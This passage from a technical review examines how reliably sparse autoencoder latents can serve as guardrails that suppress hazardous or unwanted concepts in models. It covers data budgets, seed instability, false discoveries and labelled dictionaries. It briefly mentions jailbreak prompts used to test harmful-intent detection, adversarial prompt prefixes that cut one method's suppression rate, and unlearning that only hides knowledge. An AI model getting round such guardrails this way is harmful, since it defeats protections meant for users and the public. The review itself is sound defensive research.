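Zhang and Wang examined SAEs trained on more typical amounts of text and found that mixing is somewhat worse in the dominant latents, those with the largest average share of an SAE's total activity. They gave a language model a description of each sampled latent and three passages, and asked it to order the passages by how active the latent was. The model got the whole order right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% of the time for the rest. Random guessing would be right 17% of the time.

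The average gap is small, but it was about 5 points in top-k SAEs and 6 in BatchTopK SAEs. JumpReLU SAEs showed no significant gap, perhaps only because the ones tested had many active latents. A low score can also reflect a poor description, so Zhang and Wang repeated the test on SAEs trained on artificial data with known concepts. The dominant latents were again less often confined to one concept. A guardrail that suppresses the latents whose removal changes an activation most is therefore slightly more likely to affect other concepts too.

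An operator can't measure P directly, because nobody knows a real model's true concepts, and the available substitutes may be misleading. Mencattini and colleagues compared pairs of public SAEs in which one had both lower error and fewer active latents. Their theory predicts that this SAE should be more polysemantic. On top-k SAEs for a Gemma model, the usual automated interpretability score contradicted this prediction in 89% of pairs, and none of the nine measures they tested agreed well with it.

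They conclude that the measures are unreliable, but the problem could equally be the theory. It limits how good an SAE can be at a given rate and error, but it doesn't rank any two trained SAEs, and one may be better than the other in all three respects.

### Separate latents with overlapping directions

Even two latents that each represent a single concept can affect one another if their decoder directions overlap. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) studied pairs of latents with unrelated descriptions in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-70M. When they pushed the activation along one latent's direction, the model's predictions shifted toward words associated with the other. The shift was generally larger when the directions overlapped more. This relationship remained after they controlled for similarity in meaning, though it was much weaker in GPT-2 Small.

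They added directions to the activation rather than subtracting them, as damping does, but a small subtraction should have roughly the opposite effect. An operator who reads only the two labels would have no reason to expect this.

The overlap is easy to compute before any edit, and *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) tested whether it predicts the damage. For 300 latents in each of four models, Duan added one unit of the latent's direction to the activation and counted how many latents in a later layer changed noticeably. In GPT-2 Small, latents whose directions were close to many others caused more of these changes, with a rank correlation of 0.47. The best predictor varied by model. In Pythia-70M and Llama 3.1 8B, it was how strongly the latent's direction directly affected token scores.

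Duan combined several predictors and could then pick out cleaner latents before steering with them. In Llama, latents predicted to be clean caused about a quarter fewer changes in other latents than those predicted to be messy, for the same effect on the output. With a dictionary four times as large, side effects were still predictable, but the selection no longer gave the same benefit. An operator could use such a screen to choose between latents to damp, but would need to retest it for each model and dictionary. The screen also can't help when the only latent for an unwanted concept is polysemantic.

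## What goes wrong when there is too little data?

A feature guardrail has three data requirements, and meeting one doesn't guarantee meeting the others. Training the SAE takes a large number of activations. The text that produces them has to contain the unwanted concept often enough for the SAE to give it a latent. The operator then needs labelled examples, split into a forget set and a retain set, to find that latent among thousands. A low reconstruction error doesn't show that any of these requirements has been met.

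### How many activations does a dictionary need?

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25, 50 and 500 million tokens of web text. They used four SAE designs, with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, on three language models. For the smaller budgets, they kept a random 1%, 5% or 10% of the activations from the 500-million-token stream. They compared each resulting SAE with the 500-million-token reference.

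Training on less data hardly hurt reconstruction. One BatchTopK SAE for Gemma 2 2B scored 0.979 when trained on 5 million tokens and 0.987 when trained on 500 million. A score of 1 means the model predicts text as well from the SAE's reconstruction as from the original activation, and 0 means it predicts as badly as when the activation is set to zero.

The latents themselves changed much more. Ghosh and colleagues paired each latent with one in the reference SAE twice, once by encoder rows and once by decoder directions. They counted a latent as matched if both pairings gave the same partner and both cosine similarities were above 0.7.

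| Model | SAE design | Matched at 5M tokens | At 25M | At 50M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Pythia 160M | ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |
| Pythia 160M | BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |

Partners below the threshold can have quite different meanings. In one pair with a similarity of around 0.5, the 5-million-token latent responded to medical topics, particularly cancer, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code.

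Even these match rates may be inflated. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched features have the same position in both dictionaries (2782 in one pair and 1507 in the other). This would be very unlikely unless both SAEs started from the same random weights, and SAEs that start from different weights would probably match less often.

For suppression, the effect of more data depended heavily on the SAE. The test builds on Farrell and colleagues' clamping of biology latents, and a higher score means that the edit removes more hazardous knowledge while preserving other knowledge. Ghosh and colleagues ran it only on Gemma 2 2B and found it the most sensitive of their tests to how the SAE was configured. These are five of the configurations:

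| SAE | 5M tokens | 25M | 50M | 500M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 65,000 latents, strongest sparsity penalty | 0.154 | 0.169 | 0.137 | 0.030 |
| BatchTopK, 16,000 latents, 80 active | 0.041 | 0.101 | 0.024 | 0.065 |
| BatchTopK, 65,000 latents, 160 active | 0.015 | 0.037 | 0.041 | 0.084 |
| JumpReLU, 65,000 latents, 160 active | 0.043 | 0.047 | 0.099 | 0.308 |
| Matryoshka, 16,000 latents, 160 active | 0.028 | 0.017 | 0.024 | 0.011 |

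A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct the activation from its first few latents alone, as well as from all of them. More data helped the JumpReLU SAE a great deal, while the ReLU SAE scored five times as high with 5 million tokens as with 500 million. Averaged over all ReLU configurations, the reference budget scored within 0.01 of every smaller budget. For BatchTopK it scored 0.044 to 0.060 higher, but only the comparison with 50 million tokens was statistically significant (p = 0.005). That was one of 48 comparisons, and two or three of those would be expected to pass a 5% threshold by chance.

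The study therefore doesn't show that a smaller budget always makes a worse guardrail. In the ReLU SAEs, absorption, a flaw in which a specific latent fires in place of a general one on some inputs, was less common at every smaller budget. Ghosh and colleagues also tried keeping the most varied activations instead of random ones, but this made reconstruction worse and did not reliably improve suppression.

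The study also doesn't show that a specialist dataset is big enough. Many such datasets contain far fewer than 5 million tokens. For example, Aswal and Hudelot trained their SAE on about 1.2 million tokens of harmful prompts. The study's 5 million tokens also came from throughout a stream 100 times as long, so they covered much more varied text than a single specialist source would. If 80 of 16,384 latents are active on each token, the average latent is active about 24,000 times in 5 million tokens but only about 490 times in 100,000. A rare latent might be active only once or twice in those 100,000 tokens.

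Ghosh and colleagues say they used each activation once and trained for the same number of steps at every budget, but with a fixed batch size these can't both be true. A single pass through 5 million activations would take about 2,400 steps, whereas the sparsity penalty took 5,000 steps to reach full strength. The small-budget ReLU SAEs ended up about as sparse as the reference, so they probably trained for longer on repeated activations. An operator who makes only one pass through a small dataset could get worse results.

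### Latents that depend on the random seed

Two SAEs can differ even when they train on the same data, because training starts from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. The match rate between two such SAEs is therefore the ceiling against which to compare the match rates above. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the seed and applied the same matching rule. For Pythia 160M, two top-k SAEs with about 32,000 latents shared 42% of them after 8 billion tokens. For Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 latents shared 30%.

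A low match rate between SAEs does not necessarily mean there was too little data. The rate rose with longer training, but it fell as dictionaries grew, and it was higher for ReLU SAEs than for top-k ones. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, about 35% of each SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of these unshared latents have clear meanings. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicts its activity well. But when it is matched to a latent in another SAE, their similarity is only about 0.1. An operator could find a good latent for an unwanted concept in one training run and no similar latent in the next.

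Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 top-k SAEs on GPT-2 and looked for each latent's decoder direction in the other 95. On average, a direction reappeared in 75% of them. Most latents were either stable, reappearing in nearly every SAE, or unstable, reappearing in almost none. Removing unstable latents did much less damage to reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents.

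Unstable latents also tended to track the surface form of text. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% of stable ones. Unstable latents were also active less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Paulo and Belrose likewise found that the rarest latents were the least likely to be shared. Hazardous topics are usually rare, so a hazardous topic's latent may well be unstable even if the topic matters to the operator.

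Together, the unstable latents covered much the same part of activation space in every SAE. Many pairs of directions can span the same plane, and each training run may learn a different pair. If an unwanted concept lies in such a region, damping one latent could work in one SAE and fail in another, while damping every latent in the region might work in both. Gerasimov and colleagues did not test this, but they built new SAEs from latents that recur across seeds. After brief further training, the new SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary ones.

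More data alone won't guarantee that SAEs learn the same latents. Ghosh and colleagues prove that an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data converges to the same latents as one trained on all of it, but only if training finds the best solution and that solution is unique apart from the order of the latents. If several dictionaries are equally good, more data doesn't determine which one training finds.

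### Dead latents

A dead latent takes up space in the dictionary but never activates. If a third of the latents are dead, the SAE has to represent every concept with the other two thirds, which makes it more likely to merge several concepts into one latent.

*Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of medical search, reports that 2,713 (29%) of an SAE's 9,216 latents were dead when 64 were active at a time. Allowing 256 to be active reduced the dead share to 4%. With 64 active, adding a training loss that makes dead latents reconstruct whatever the others missed left only 38 dead on average.

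Reviving latents in this way can take a lot of data. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) reports that dead latents took much longer to revive in SAEs with fewer active latents, and that some of these SAEs never reached 90% working latents.

Dead latents can also result from outliers in the activations rather than a shortage of data. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the same training recipe left almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72% dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. The study attributes the difference to these outliers, which can leave a latent dead before training begins. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, a measure of the outliers predicted how many latents would be dead at the start, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for top-k selection. An operator with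 many dead latents should therefore check the activations for outliers before collecting more text.

A latent can also look dead only because the test is too short. If it is active on one token in a million, a sample of 100,000 tokens has about a 90% chance of missing it entirely. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial data, found that many supposedly dead latents were still active occasionally. A dictionary with hardly any dead latents can still be bad. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) describes an SAE, tested on similar artificial data, that had only two dead latents but recovered the true features less well than another method.

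### Memorised examples

With very little data, an SAE can reconstruct its training examples without learning anything that applies to new ones. In the extreme case, it gives each example its own latent, so a latent that appears to represent toxins may represent only one paragraph about toxins.

In *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) trained SAEs with 256 latents on three reasoning datasets, using 300 prompts from each. They averaged each prompt's activations into a single vector and kept 13 latents active per prompt. The average latent was therefore active on only about 15 prompts, and some had the same value on every prompt. The latents identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy, but Meherab and colleagues used the same prompts for training and evaluation, and acknowledge that the latents may have picked up the prompts'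 format.

An SAE can also reconstruct its input well while completely failing to separate hazardous from harmless text. For *BioRefusalAudit*, DeLeeuw (2026) trained small biology SAEs during a hackathon, with a loss term meant to push hazardous and harmless prompts apart. One SAE for Gemma 2 2B reduced its reconstruction loss from 2.65 to 0.004, but its latents did not separate the two kinds of prompt. An SAE for a small Gemma 4 model failed in the same way, and DeLeeuw attributes this to a hazard set of only 22 prompts. Another SAE for Gemma 2 2B, with about 222 hazard-related samples, did maintain the separation during training. The three SAEs also differed in other ways, so comparing them isn't a controlled test of how many examples are enough.

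### When the training text rarely contains the concept

An SAE can train on billions of tokens and still have no latent for a concept that rarely appears in them. The training loss is averaged over all tokens, so how much a latent lowers it depends on how often the concept occurs and how much error the latent removes each time.

Suppose an SAE has room for one more latent. A latent for a common grammatical pattern would remove 1 unit of squared error on 1% of tokens, an average reduction of 0.01 per token. A latent for a hazardous topic would remove 100 units, but only on one token in 100,000, an average reduction of 0.001. Learning the grammatical pattern therefore lowers the SAE's error more. Ten times as much of the same text wouldn't change this, because both concepts would occur ten times as often. The operator needs a larger dictionary, or text in which the hazardous topic is more common.

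For example, Google trained its first public SAEs for its Gemma 2 chat models on activations from ordinary web text formatted as user prompts, without any of the models' own replies. In a 2025 research update from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether SAE latents could detect harmful intent in prompts, including prompts with kinds of jailbreak they had not used for training. They compared the latents with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the whole activation, and the probe was almost perfect.

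No single latent could separate even the training prompts. About 20 latents together could, but they did clearly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Smith and colleagues then continued training the SAEs on real chats, which closed about half the gap. Training new SAEs on chats alone worked about as well.

The choice of training text was part of the problem, but apparently not all of it. Adding the harmful-intent prompts to the SAE's training data made no significant difference. A linear probe also did worse on the SAE's reconstructions than on the original activations, so some of the information about harmful intent was in the reconstruction error, which damping can't affect. Smith and colleagues suggest that the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case no amount of chat data would produce a single latent for it.

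Training an SAE on specialist text can also help. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares SAEs trained only on medical text with general-purpose ones. On medical text, the specialist SAEs explained more of the activation, their latents matched clinical concepts better, and steering with those latents was more precise. The paper attributes this to the SAE's limited number of latents all being used for one field.

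Restricting the training text to one field usually leaves much less of it, which again risks unstable or memorised latents. A guardrail also runs on every request, and an SAE trained only on medical text may activate its latents unpredictably on a question about football. Continuing to train a general SAE on specialist text, as Smith and colleagues did with chats, seems a reasonable compromise. They recommend it for chat models, and it requires much less new data than training a new SAE from scratch.

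### Few labelled examples and thousands of latents

Even a good SAE is of little use if the operator can't tell which latents to damp. With few labelled examples, some latents will separate the forget set from the retain set by chance. Suppose the forget set has five hazardous texts and the retain set has five harmless ones. An unrelated latent whose values never tie has a 1 in 252 chance of ranking all the hazardous texts above all the harmless ones. In a dictionary of 12,288 such latents, about 49 would do so.

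Yu and Olson (2026) faced this problem in *VFUSE*. They studied RFdiffusion3, a model that designs proteins, because someone could use such a model to build new versions of a toxin. Their SAE had 12,288 latents, all active at least some of the time, and explained 96.9% of the variance in the activations. They trained it on a separate set of proteins, so the SAE wasn't short of data, but they had few labelled examples to search it with. They describe these as 275 pairs of virulent and harmless proteins, but their five test groups add up to 275 designs, so 275 is probably the total number of designs, not pairs.

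They averaged each latent over a whole design and measured how well the average separated the two classes. The best latent, number 639, had an AUROC of 0.819 (the abstract gives 0.84), meaning that a randomly chosen hazardous design would have a higher value than a randomly chosen harmless one about 82% of the time. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

Chance can't explain a score that high. If the designs were split about evenly between the two classes, an unrelated latent's score would typically differ from 0.5 by 0.035, and the best of 12,288 unrelated latents would score about 0.64. But latent 639 would still be a poor trigger. If its values followed bell curves of equal width in the two classes, a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless designs would catch only about 36% of hazardous ones.

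More worryingly, the latents may respond to something other than hazard. Related proteins have similar structures, so a latent that responds to one family of snake toxins could do well if the dataset contains many of those toxins. Yu and Olson checked for this with a classifier that uses all the latents together. Its AUROC was 0.877 when they divided the designs at random into training and test groups, but fell to 0.817 when they kept related proteins in the same group. Results for the individual test groups in the second case ranged from 0.717 to 0.982.

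Each group had only 54 to 59 designs, but sampling error alone would probably produce a smaller spread, so some protein families may be harder to recognise than others. The wide spread also makes it hard to tell whether the SAE helped. A classifier on the original activations had an AUROC of 0.763, and the difference of 0.054 is about half the standard deviation between groups.

Yu and Olson describe grouping related proteins for the classifiers but not for single latents, so the scores for single latents may be inflated. They also left viral proteins out of the harmless set, so a latent that responds to viral proteins in general, including harmless ones, could appear to detect hazard.

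The audit also included a failed attempt to steer the model. For ten hazardous inputs, the researchers added a direction to the activations at four strengths and scored the resulting designs with a separate virulence classifier. The scores did not change. However, the direction was the difference between the average activations of hazardous and harmless designs, not the decoder direction of a latent. The failure is therefore not evidence that damping latent 639 would fail, though the audit also provides no evidence that it would work.

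### Controlling false discoveries

Testing thousands of latents requires a stricter threshold than the usual 5%, at which hundreds of unrelated latents would pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, to about 0.000004 for 12,288 latents, which makes even one false discovery unlikely. With few examples, the corrected threshold may be impossible to meet. With ten hazardous and ten harmless texts, even a latent that separates them perfectly gets a p-value of about 0.00001 in a two-sided rank test, which is still too high.

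The Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which Assogba and colleagues used to choose latents for their jailbreak defence, limits only the expected share of false discoveries. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and looks for the last one that satisfies

```
p-value at position i  ≤  (i / number of latents) × target share
```

It then accepts that latent and every latent before it. Yu and Olson used a target of 5% and accepted about 340 latents at the best layer. The 340th p-value therefore had to be below about 0.0014, and about 17 of the accepted latents could be false positives. The procedure limits chance associations, but it doesn't correct for confounders such as protein family. If most of the hazardous proteins come from snakes, a latent that recognises snake proteins really is associated with the hazard label.

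Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controls false discoveries with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the latents. A knockoff has the same correlations with the other latents as the original does, but the method generates it without using the labels, so it can't carry any extra information about them. A classifier then learns from the latents and the knockoffs together:

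```
W = |classifier's weight on the latent| − |weight on its knockoff|

keep latents with W ≥ t, where t is the smallest value for which
(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t)  ≤  0.1
```

An irrelevant latent is as likely to score below its knockoff as above it. The number of latents that score below their knockoffs by at least a given margin therefore estimates how many irrelevant ones score above theirs by at least that margin. Enkhbayar applied this to 512 latents of a small Pythia model, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. The method kept 129 latents at a target of 10% false discoveries, so at most 11 can have scored below their knockoffs by at least the threshold margin.

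The test doesn't establish Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% of latents are noise or spurious correlations. A latent can fail because there were too few sentences to detect its effect. It can also fail because another latent carries the same information, since the method measures what each latent adds to the others. Missing these redundant latents is a drawback for a guardrail, which has to damp every near-duplicate.

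Knockoffs are also hard to use when data is scarce. Enkhbayar's version needs more examples than latents to estimate the correlations, so it began with only the 512 most active of 32,768 latents. This step could easily discard the latent for a rare hazard. With 275 proteins, Yu and Olson would have had to discard about 98% of their latents first. The guarantee also assumes that the artificial copies follow the latents' true distribution, but Enkhbayar generated them from a bell-shaped distribution, and most latents are usually zero.

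### Null controls and tests of the effect

A null control is a candidate known to be meaningless that is put through the same test as the real ones. If it passes, the test is too easy. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) applies such controls to SAEs at two layers in each of two Pythia models. The researchers linked each latent to the next token that was most overrepresented where the latent was active, and accepted the link if that token was more than four times as common there as elsewhere. They then tried random directions, scrambled latents, noisy copies of latents and nearly dead latents. All 16 of these controls failed the test.

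The researchers next tested whether the accepted latents affected the model's predictions as expected. They zeroed each latent and kept the reconstruction error. If the latent was correctly linked to a token, zeroing it should have worsened predictions of that token more than predictions of other tokens. That happened for 45% of the accepted latents, but for only 0.5% of similarly active latents linked to other tokens.

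The association was therefore informative, but an operator who relied on it alone would often choose a latent whose removal had no specific effect. Some of the failures may be due to limitations of the test. The researchers also ran positive controls, which were directions that should affect the token according to the model's gradients. In the smaller Pythia model, the test detected 90% of the controls, and 40% of the accepted latents passed. In the larger model, the controls often had the wrong effect, so failures there are harder to interpret.

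The researchers also had too little data to test 191 of the 600 latents they selected, because the token associated with each one occurred too rarely in the text set aside for testing. For a rare hazard, an operator may have enough examples to choose a latent but too few left to test whether damping it works.

### Checks before trusting a small dictionary

These checks follow from the failures above, and the first ones are the cheapest.

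1. **Count the examples.** Find out how often the concept occurs in the SAE's training text, and how many separate documents activate each chosen latent. A latent that is active on only three documents may have memorised them.
2. **Split the data by source.** Use different examples to train the SAE, choose the latents and test the edit. Keep related examples, such as proteins from one family or prompts from one template, in the same part. DeLeeuw also calculated a score for how far a model's answer diverges from the activity of its latents. It was higher on average for hazardous prompts than for harmless ones when DeLeeuw calibrated it on those same prompts, but calibrating it on differently framed prompts reversed the order.
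3. **Look for the concept in the reconstruction.** Train a simple classifier to detect the concept from the original activations, and another to detect it from the SAE's reconstructions. If the second does clearly worse on new examples, the dictionary is missing part of the concept.
4. **Shuffle the labels.** Assign the hazardous and harmless labels at random, keeping related examples together, and repeat the whole selection many times. If the best latents score nearly as well with shuffled labels, the original scores mean little.
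5. **Train the SAE again with a different seed.** Repeat the selection from the beginning and compare what the two guardrails suppress. The individual latents may differ without doing any harm, but if only one of the guardrails works, its success may not survive the next retraining.
6. **Damp some other latents.** Choose latents that are as active as the selected ones but have nothing to do with the concept, and apply the same edit to new text. If they suppress the concept just as well, the edit works by disrupting the model. Include a direction that is known to affect the concept too, since a test that can't detect its effect can't rule out any other.

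## Do other dictionaries or methods do better?

An ordinary SAE learns features that help it reconstruct activations, and its training doesn't identify the concepts an operator will later want to suppress. Some researchers have added concept labels to the training. Others have looked for cleaner units in the model itself or have done without a dictionary. Several of these methods are more selective than an ordinary SAE, but those that rely on labels work best for concepts listed in advance.

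### Adding labels to the training

The simplest approach is to reserve one latent for the unwanted concept, as Härle, Friedrich and colleagues did in *SCAR* (2024) for toxicity. They trained a top-k SAE on one layer of Llama 3 8B with an extra term in the loss:

```
loss = reconstruction error + cross-entropy( sigmoid(h₀), y )
```

Here h₀ is the reserved latent's score before top-k selection, and y is the toxicity of the whole prompt, from 0 to 1. Every token in a prompt gets the same y, but a word like "the" occurs in both toxic and harmless prompts, so its labels average out. The operator doesn't have to search for the right latent, and the concept gets a latent even if it is too rare for an ordinary SAE to learn.

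Härle and colleagues multiplied h₀ by −100 during generation to suppress toxicity. The toxicity of the model's continuations fell by about 15% on average and by up to 30% after highly toxic prompts, while scores on standard benchmarks barely changed. When they tried to steer with an SAE trained without labels, the model wrote nonsense. The labels clearly helped, but the guardrail is still weak because it leaves at least 70% of the toxicity in place.

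The multiplier may be part of the problem. The extra loss is lowest when sigmoid(h₀) equals the text's toxicity y, so h₀ is near 2.2 when y is 0.9 and near −2.2 when y is 0.1. Multiplying by −100 turns these into −220 and +220, so the edit should push harmless tokens toward toxicity. Editing only tokens with a positive h₀ would avoid this.

SAEmnesia, the labelled SAE for image generators from Cassano and colleagues, covers 20 objects and 50 styles. It starts from an ordinary trained SAE and assigns each concept the latent that already responds to it most specifically. Further training teaches that latent to activate whenever the prompt names its concept. This addresses feature splitting, so the operator edits only one latent per object, while SAeUron, the unlabelled method, can need up to 30. Tuning SAeUron means trying 7 multipliers with each of 30 latent counts, or 210 combinations per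 object, while SAEmnesia needs only the 7 multipliers.

| Method, removing objects | Removed object not recognized | Other objects recognized | Styles recognized | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEmnesia | 94.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% | 91.5% |
| SAeUron, as Cassano and colleagues ran it | 87.2% | 85.6% | 74.1% | 82.3% |
| SAeUron, as originally published | 78.8% | 95.5% | 95.6% | 90.0% |
| SalUn (retrains selected weights) | 86.9% | 96.4% | 99.6% | 94.3% |

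Cassano and colleagues report that SAEmnesia scores 9.2 points higher than SAeUron, but the gain is only 1.5 points against SAeUron's published scores. In that second comparison, SAEmnesia removes more and preserves less, which might only mean that its edits are stronger. Its advantage is clearer when objects are removed one after another. After nine removals, SAEmnesia still suppressed the objects in 92.4% of cases, against 64% for SAeUron, and preserved 60.9% of everything else, against 48.4%. It also held up better when an attacker optimized a prefix for the prompt, although its suppression rate still fell from 97.6% to 57.5%.

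Similar objects still interfere with one another. SAEmnesia's training penalizes correlation between object latents and style latents but not between two object latents, and the term that uses the labels never penalizes the cat latent for activating on a dog. Even a latent that matches its concept well doesn't guarantee a clean edit. *Look But Don't Touch* reports that a vision-language model flagged artifacts in about half of the images SAEmnesia produced.

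### Isolating a single person

A request to forget one person is harder than a request to forget cats, because text about that person is almost identical to text about anyone else. Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, explain why an ordinary SAE does badly here. If concepts are uncorrelated, the reconstruction loss splits into one term per concept:

```
reconstruction loss = Σ E_j (1 − C_j)
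```

E_j, the energy of concept j, is the average squared length of its part of the activation, and C_j is the share of that energy the SAE captures. Suppose the general format of questions and answers has an energy of 100, and the facts about one author have an energy of 0.3. Capturing another 1% of the format's energy lowers the loss by 1, while capturing all the energy of the facts about the author lowers it by only 0.3.

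The imbalance in this example is close to one that Zehavi and colleagues measured in a small Qwen model. The three main directions of background text had 329 times the energy of the three main directions left in the forget text after the researchers removed the background directions from it. The removal accounts for some of this gap, but they found a far smaller gap when they split the same data at random.

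Their alternative, SCALPEL, rewards selectivity directly. For each invented author in a benchmark called TOFU, a language model rewrites the facts as biographies, questions and paraphrases, and a translation model converts them into other languages and back. Names and dates stay fixed while the wording changes. The SAE then gets an extra loss for each token:

```
loss_i = −log( A⁺ / (A⁺ + A⁻) )
```

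A⁺ is the sum of exp(similarity / τ) between the token's code and the codes of other tokens about the same author, where τ is a constant. A⁻ is the same sum over contrasting tokens, mainly from retained authors and Wikipedia. The loss is low when texts about one author share latents that background text doesn't use. SCALPEL also divides the dictionary into a block for shared structure and a block for specific targets, and edits only latents in the target block.

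Zehavi and colleagues score each latent by dividing its average contribution on text about the author by its average contribution on background text. The five highest-scoring latents per author averaged 1.9 in an ordinary SAE, 4.0 with the extra loss alone, and 24.5 in SCALPEL. On average, removing a latent that scores 1.9 changes activations on background text 53% as much as on text about the author, compared with 4% for a latent that scores 24.5. The score doesn't account for the latent's decoder direction, so removing either of two latents with equal scores can still do different amounts of damage.

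On three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, SCALPEL preserved more of the model's ability than an ordinary SAE at the same level of forgetting. It was also competitive with two fine-tuning methods, including RMU. These results are the best evidence so far that a dictionary can isolate a narrow target, but they all come from one benchmark of invented people whose texts share a format.

Zehavi and colleagues acknowledge that SCALPEL is a filter that leaves the knowledge in the model's weights. Fine-tuning may not remove it either. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. They found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

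The main drawback of labels is that each new concept needs examples and more training. Cassano and colleagues suggest that an operator can skip the retraining by searching SAEmnesia's existing latents for the new concept, but that brings back the problems of ordinary search. They also doubt that one latent per concept would work for a vocabulary of 20,000 concepts. A related method, Sparse Concept Anchoring, pulls labelled examples toward a direction chosen in advance, but researchers have so far shown it only on toy models.

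### Splitting a neuron by its inputs

If one latent stands for both explosives and baking, its value doesn't reveal which of them is present. The units that feed into a mixed neuron may still differ between its concepts, and Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, use this to split neurons without labels:

1. Collect the image patches that activate the neuron most strongly.
2. For each patch, multiply each incoming weight by the activity of the unit it comes from, which gives that unit's contribution.
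3. Group patches with similar patterns of contributions. Each group should correspond to one concept.
4. Replace the neuron with one subunit per group. Each incoming weight goes to the subunits it clearly belongs to, or is shared equally among all of them if there is no clear owner.
5. Add the subunits together, which gives exactly the original neuron's value.

Suppose a neuron responds to dogs and violins. Its incoming weights are 3 from a unit for fur, 2 from a unit for strings and 1 from a unit for indoor light. The dog subunit gets weights of 3, 0 and 0.5, and the violin subunit gets 0, 2 and 0.5. If every unit that is present has an activity of 1, indoor photographs give these values:

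| Photograph | Dog subunit | Violin subunit | Neuron | Neuron after zeroing the dog subunit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 3.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Violin | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Dog and violin | 3.5 | 2.5 | 6 | 2.5 |

Damping a shared latent can't handle the case in the last row, where both concepts are present. Here the violin's part survives intact. This works only if the preceding layer already separates the two concepts. If one unit there responds to both fur and strings, the subunits remain mixed.

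The subunits add up to the original neuron, so there is no reconstruction error that could contain part of a concept. Bağcı and colleagues compared DUNE with several dictionaries on the vision model DINOv2. They measured coherence (how similar a unit's top images are), predictability (how well a single concept predicts the unit's activity across all images), and the accuracy of image classification from the rebuilt activations. The dictionaries they tested included Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose active latents one at a time.

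| Units | Coherence | Predictability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3% |
| Top-k SAE | 47.6 | 26.7 | 82.2% |
| BatchTopK SAE | 50.6 | 30.0 | 82.1% |
| Matryoshka SAE | 52.1 | 30.2 | 82.1% |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3% |

The researchers also tested suppression on a model that captions photographs. To remove cake from a caption, they asked the model whether the image contained a cake, used gradients to find the subunits that most favoured "Yes" over "No", and set those subunits to a negative multiple of their highest value. At several levels of removal, the captions kept more of the other objects than when the researchers edited the original neurons or the latents of the four best SAEs. DUNE therefore improved selectivity, but the edit was still a strong negative clamp, so the test doesn't show whether gentle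 damping would have worked.

DUNE splits each neuron separately, so many neurons may have a subunit for the same concept, and an operator would have to find every one of those subunits. The subunits are also rarely zero. A trigger that counts active latents, like the one in Dynamic SAE Guardrails, would therefore need a threshold for each subunit. DUNE currently works on linear layers and one type of convolution, but not on attention.

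### Are ordinary neurons clean enough?

If Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main function, an operator could damp neurons directly without training anything. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to neurons that come to detect related concepts during training. One neuron that detected the letter pair "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that pair. The side effects of damping such a neuron would be easier to foresee than those of damping one that mixes cats and cars, but the neuron might still be too broad to suppress. Cammarata also found that neurons in smaller vision networks cover coarser concepts, such as all cars instead of one type.

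Tigges and colleagues tested how well short descriptions capture the neurons of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. A language model that read a neuron's description could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. But random text is an easy comparison. An operator who wants to suppress bomb-making needs to know whether the neuron also responds to mining or fireworks.

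Shone and Dunlap ran the most relevant tests. They chose neurons using the passages that activate them, automatic descriptions and the tokens they promote. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activity. Steering with these vectors worked about as well as trained methods. It avoids both the shortage of training data and the reconstruction error, but adding a neuron's vector is a different edit from turning the neuron down.

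Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Damping one clean neuron is therefore unlikely to suppress a piece of knowledge. Finding the neurons to damp may also get harder as models grow, since inneratom-ai found that larger models need more neurons on each token.

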